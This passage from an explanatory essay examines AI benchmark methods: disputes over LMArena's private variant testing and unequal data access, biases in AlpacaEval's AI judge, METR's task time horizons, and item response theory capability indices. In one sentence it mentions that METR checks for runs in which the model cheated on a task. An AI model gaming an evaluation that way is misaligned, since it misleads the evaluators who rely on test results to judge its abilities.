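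### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the arena. It covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

#### Private testing

Companies could enter unnamed versions of a model, look at the scores, and publish only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta entered between January and March 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google entered in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

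To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, and these scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly attributes the first gap to ordinary noise. From the published margins, the difference between the copies has a standard error of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 or more would appear by chance over a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this noise when it keeps the higher score. The second gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version.

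The two sides also disagreed about the effect of testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the result depended entirely on how much spread they had assumed between variants, and put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out this objection, specifies that the 50 entries were identical.

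These figures measure different things. After 3,000 votes without ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies will on average be rated 14 points, or 2.2 standard errors, too high. That is close to LMArena's figure, and the excess will gradually disappear as new votes come in. When the variants differ, most of the gain comes from finding one that voters like better, and that part of the gain will remain.

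LMArena considers this second kind of gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help people find their best model. It still gives the developer an advantage over one who enters only one version, just as a new method with 100 tuning runs has an advantage over a baseline with one. Voters may also prefer the top variant because of its style.

Meta provided an example just before the paper appeared. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on their leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version Meta had released to the public to the leaderboard.

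#### Unequal data

Providers whose models appear in the arena can collect the prompts visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

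LMArena objected that an early draft put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. In the published paper, fully open-source models have a share of 8.9%, and including open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of arena data by training versions of a model with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 205 Elo points, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show what would happen in the arena, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and arena rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not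 hold for a model trained on prompts like those in the test.

They also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' prompts change over time, so a retired model's rating comes from different prompts and opponents than a current model's.

#### What has changed

The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* addresses some of the criticisms. The site now keeps a public list of retired models and logs changes to its methods. A developer that announces a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If the site collected votes before a model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The site also reweights votes when it fits the ratings, to correct for some models appearing more often than others.

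Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena limit private variants, for instance to three at a time, and publish every score. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test is finished. They still receive conversation data from these tests.

A stable rating requires at least 1,000 votes. If 27 identical variants each had that many, the highest-rated one would score about 22 points too high on average, so it is useful to label such ratings preliminary. Collecting another 9,000 votes for that variant and fitting them together with the first 1,000 would cut that average error to about 2 points.

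### Win rates scored by an AI judge

Collecting thousands of human votes takes time. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, replaces the voters with a language model as judge and the pool of opponents with a single reference model. The new model and the reference model answer the same fixed questions, the judge compares each pair of answers, and the score is the share of comparisons the new model wins.

This panel has only one member, and it becomes less useful as models improve. The table assumes 800 questions and a model that then improves by 100 Elo points.

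| Win rate now | Win rate after the gain | Increase in points | Margin of error on one win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.0% | 14.0 | ±3.5 |
| 90% | 94.1% | 4.1 | ±2.1 |
| 98% | 98.9% | 0.9 | ±1.0 |

In the last row, a large improvement changes the score too little to detect. Errors by the judge shrink the difference further. If the judge picks the wrong answer 5% of the time, a perfect model will score only 95%, and models that should score 98% and 99% will score 93.2% and 94.1%.

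The obvious remedy is a stronger reference model, which AlpacaEval adopted in its second version. But scores against the old and new references aren't comparable unless some models have been tested against both. ArenaHard instead uses harder questions, chosen to separate the leading models.

Asking more questions reduces the random error but not the judge's bias. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so AlpacaEval shuffles the order. They also favour long answers, a bias that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) aims to correct. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the question, the model and the difference in length, then uses it to estimate the win rate if the answers had been equally long.

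The correction raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98. That is good evidence that the judge can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't show that it can separate two of similar strength. The correlation also wouldn't reveal a bias that the judge shares with human voters.

Developers can still influence the corrected figure. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model scored from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length its instructions specified. That range is equivalent to 54 Elo points.

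### Tasks graded by human working time

Arenas and judged win rates measure models against other models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures them against tasks graded by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

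According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model attempts each task six times with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. METR also checks for runs in which the model cheated. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the model's horizon, the curve has the form

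P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

This is the Elo formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the opponent's rating. The exponent b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

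Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, reports that human time predicts difficulty well overall but less smoothly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. METR (2026) also notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software work. A model with a ten-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on screen-based tasks.

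#### Why METR needed harder tasks

Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks soon became too easy to measure the models' horizons precisely. For a model with a 24-hour horizon and b equal to 1, the curve predicts a 96% success rate on one-hour tasks. Such a task gives only about 15% as much information about the model's horizon as a 24-hour task does.

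METR (2026) added more long tasks to its suite in January 2026, but the suite still had only 31 that take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

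In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. If the exponential growth continues, the new tasks will also become too easy for models.

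The new set also includes work that no program can grade. For these tasks, METR again depends on human judges, as the arenas do. Newsroom America describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

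#### How far to trust the figures

If every human time in METR's data were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same, just as adding a constant to every Elo rating leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%.

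An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would distort the measured rate of progress. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Fitting difficulty and ability together

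Timing people is expensive, and most AI benchmarks have no human times at all. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to predict the times from how well models do on each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do without them. They estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark from the scores alone, using a method that educational testers call item response theory. In its usual form, the expected score is

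1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The fit adjusts all three until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, just as two engines can be compared through common opponents.

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and is anchored by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Together, these two values fix the scale's level and spacing. If the raw fit gave the two models abilities of 1.2 and 3.2, each raw unit would be worth 10 index points, and a model with a raw ability of 2.7 would score 145.

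The index can cover years of progress because new benchmarks enter as old ones stop distinguishing between models. Epoch AI has used it, along with other measures, to show that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that this evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Like an Elo rating, the index reduces a model to a single number, so a model that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at writing can score the same as one that is decent at both. Adding many similar coding benchmarks would pull the index towards coding, much as copies of a player distort a rating list.

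*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) puts robotics tasks and robot control programs on one Elo scale. Randomising the scene in one set of tasks made the typical task 424 points harder, which would cut a 50% success rate to 8%. Since June 2026 the best program has gained about 730 points a year. To last a year from September 2027, a new benchmark would need tasks spanning about 720 points, with the easiest rated 2758.

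### What carries over from engine testing

Testers of AI models still need anchors and opponents of the right strength, but matching budgets is harder than giving two game programs equal time. Before a METR test, staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and adapt it to the model. Using the same scaffold for every model would be simpler but might handicap some of them, as the fixed minute per move handicapped Stockfish. METR also checks whether a model ran out of its text allowance, because a model that does so fails the task even if it could have finished with more.

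Intervals matter even more here than in chess because they are so wide. METR puts its typical error at a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models all attempt the same tasks, but METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Graded tasks are much harder to add than games. An engine tester can run another 10,000 games overnight, but timing three people on each of METR's 31 longest tasks would take at least 744 hours of skilled work. Running the model again on the same tasks doesn't make up for having too few of them. Once a task and its solution are public, they may also end up in a model's training data, and a pass then no longer shows that the model can do that kind of work. METR therefore keeps some tasks private and requires outside companies that run open-source models for it not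 to store any of the data.
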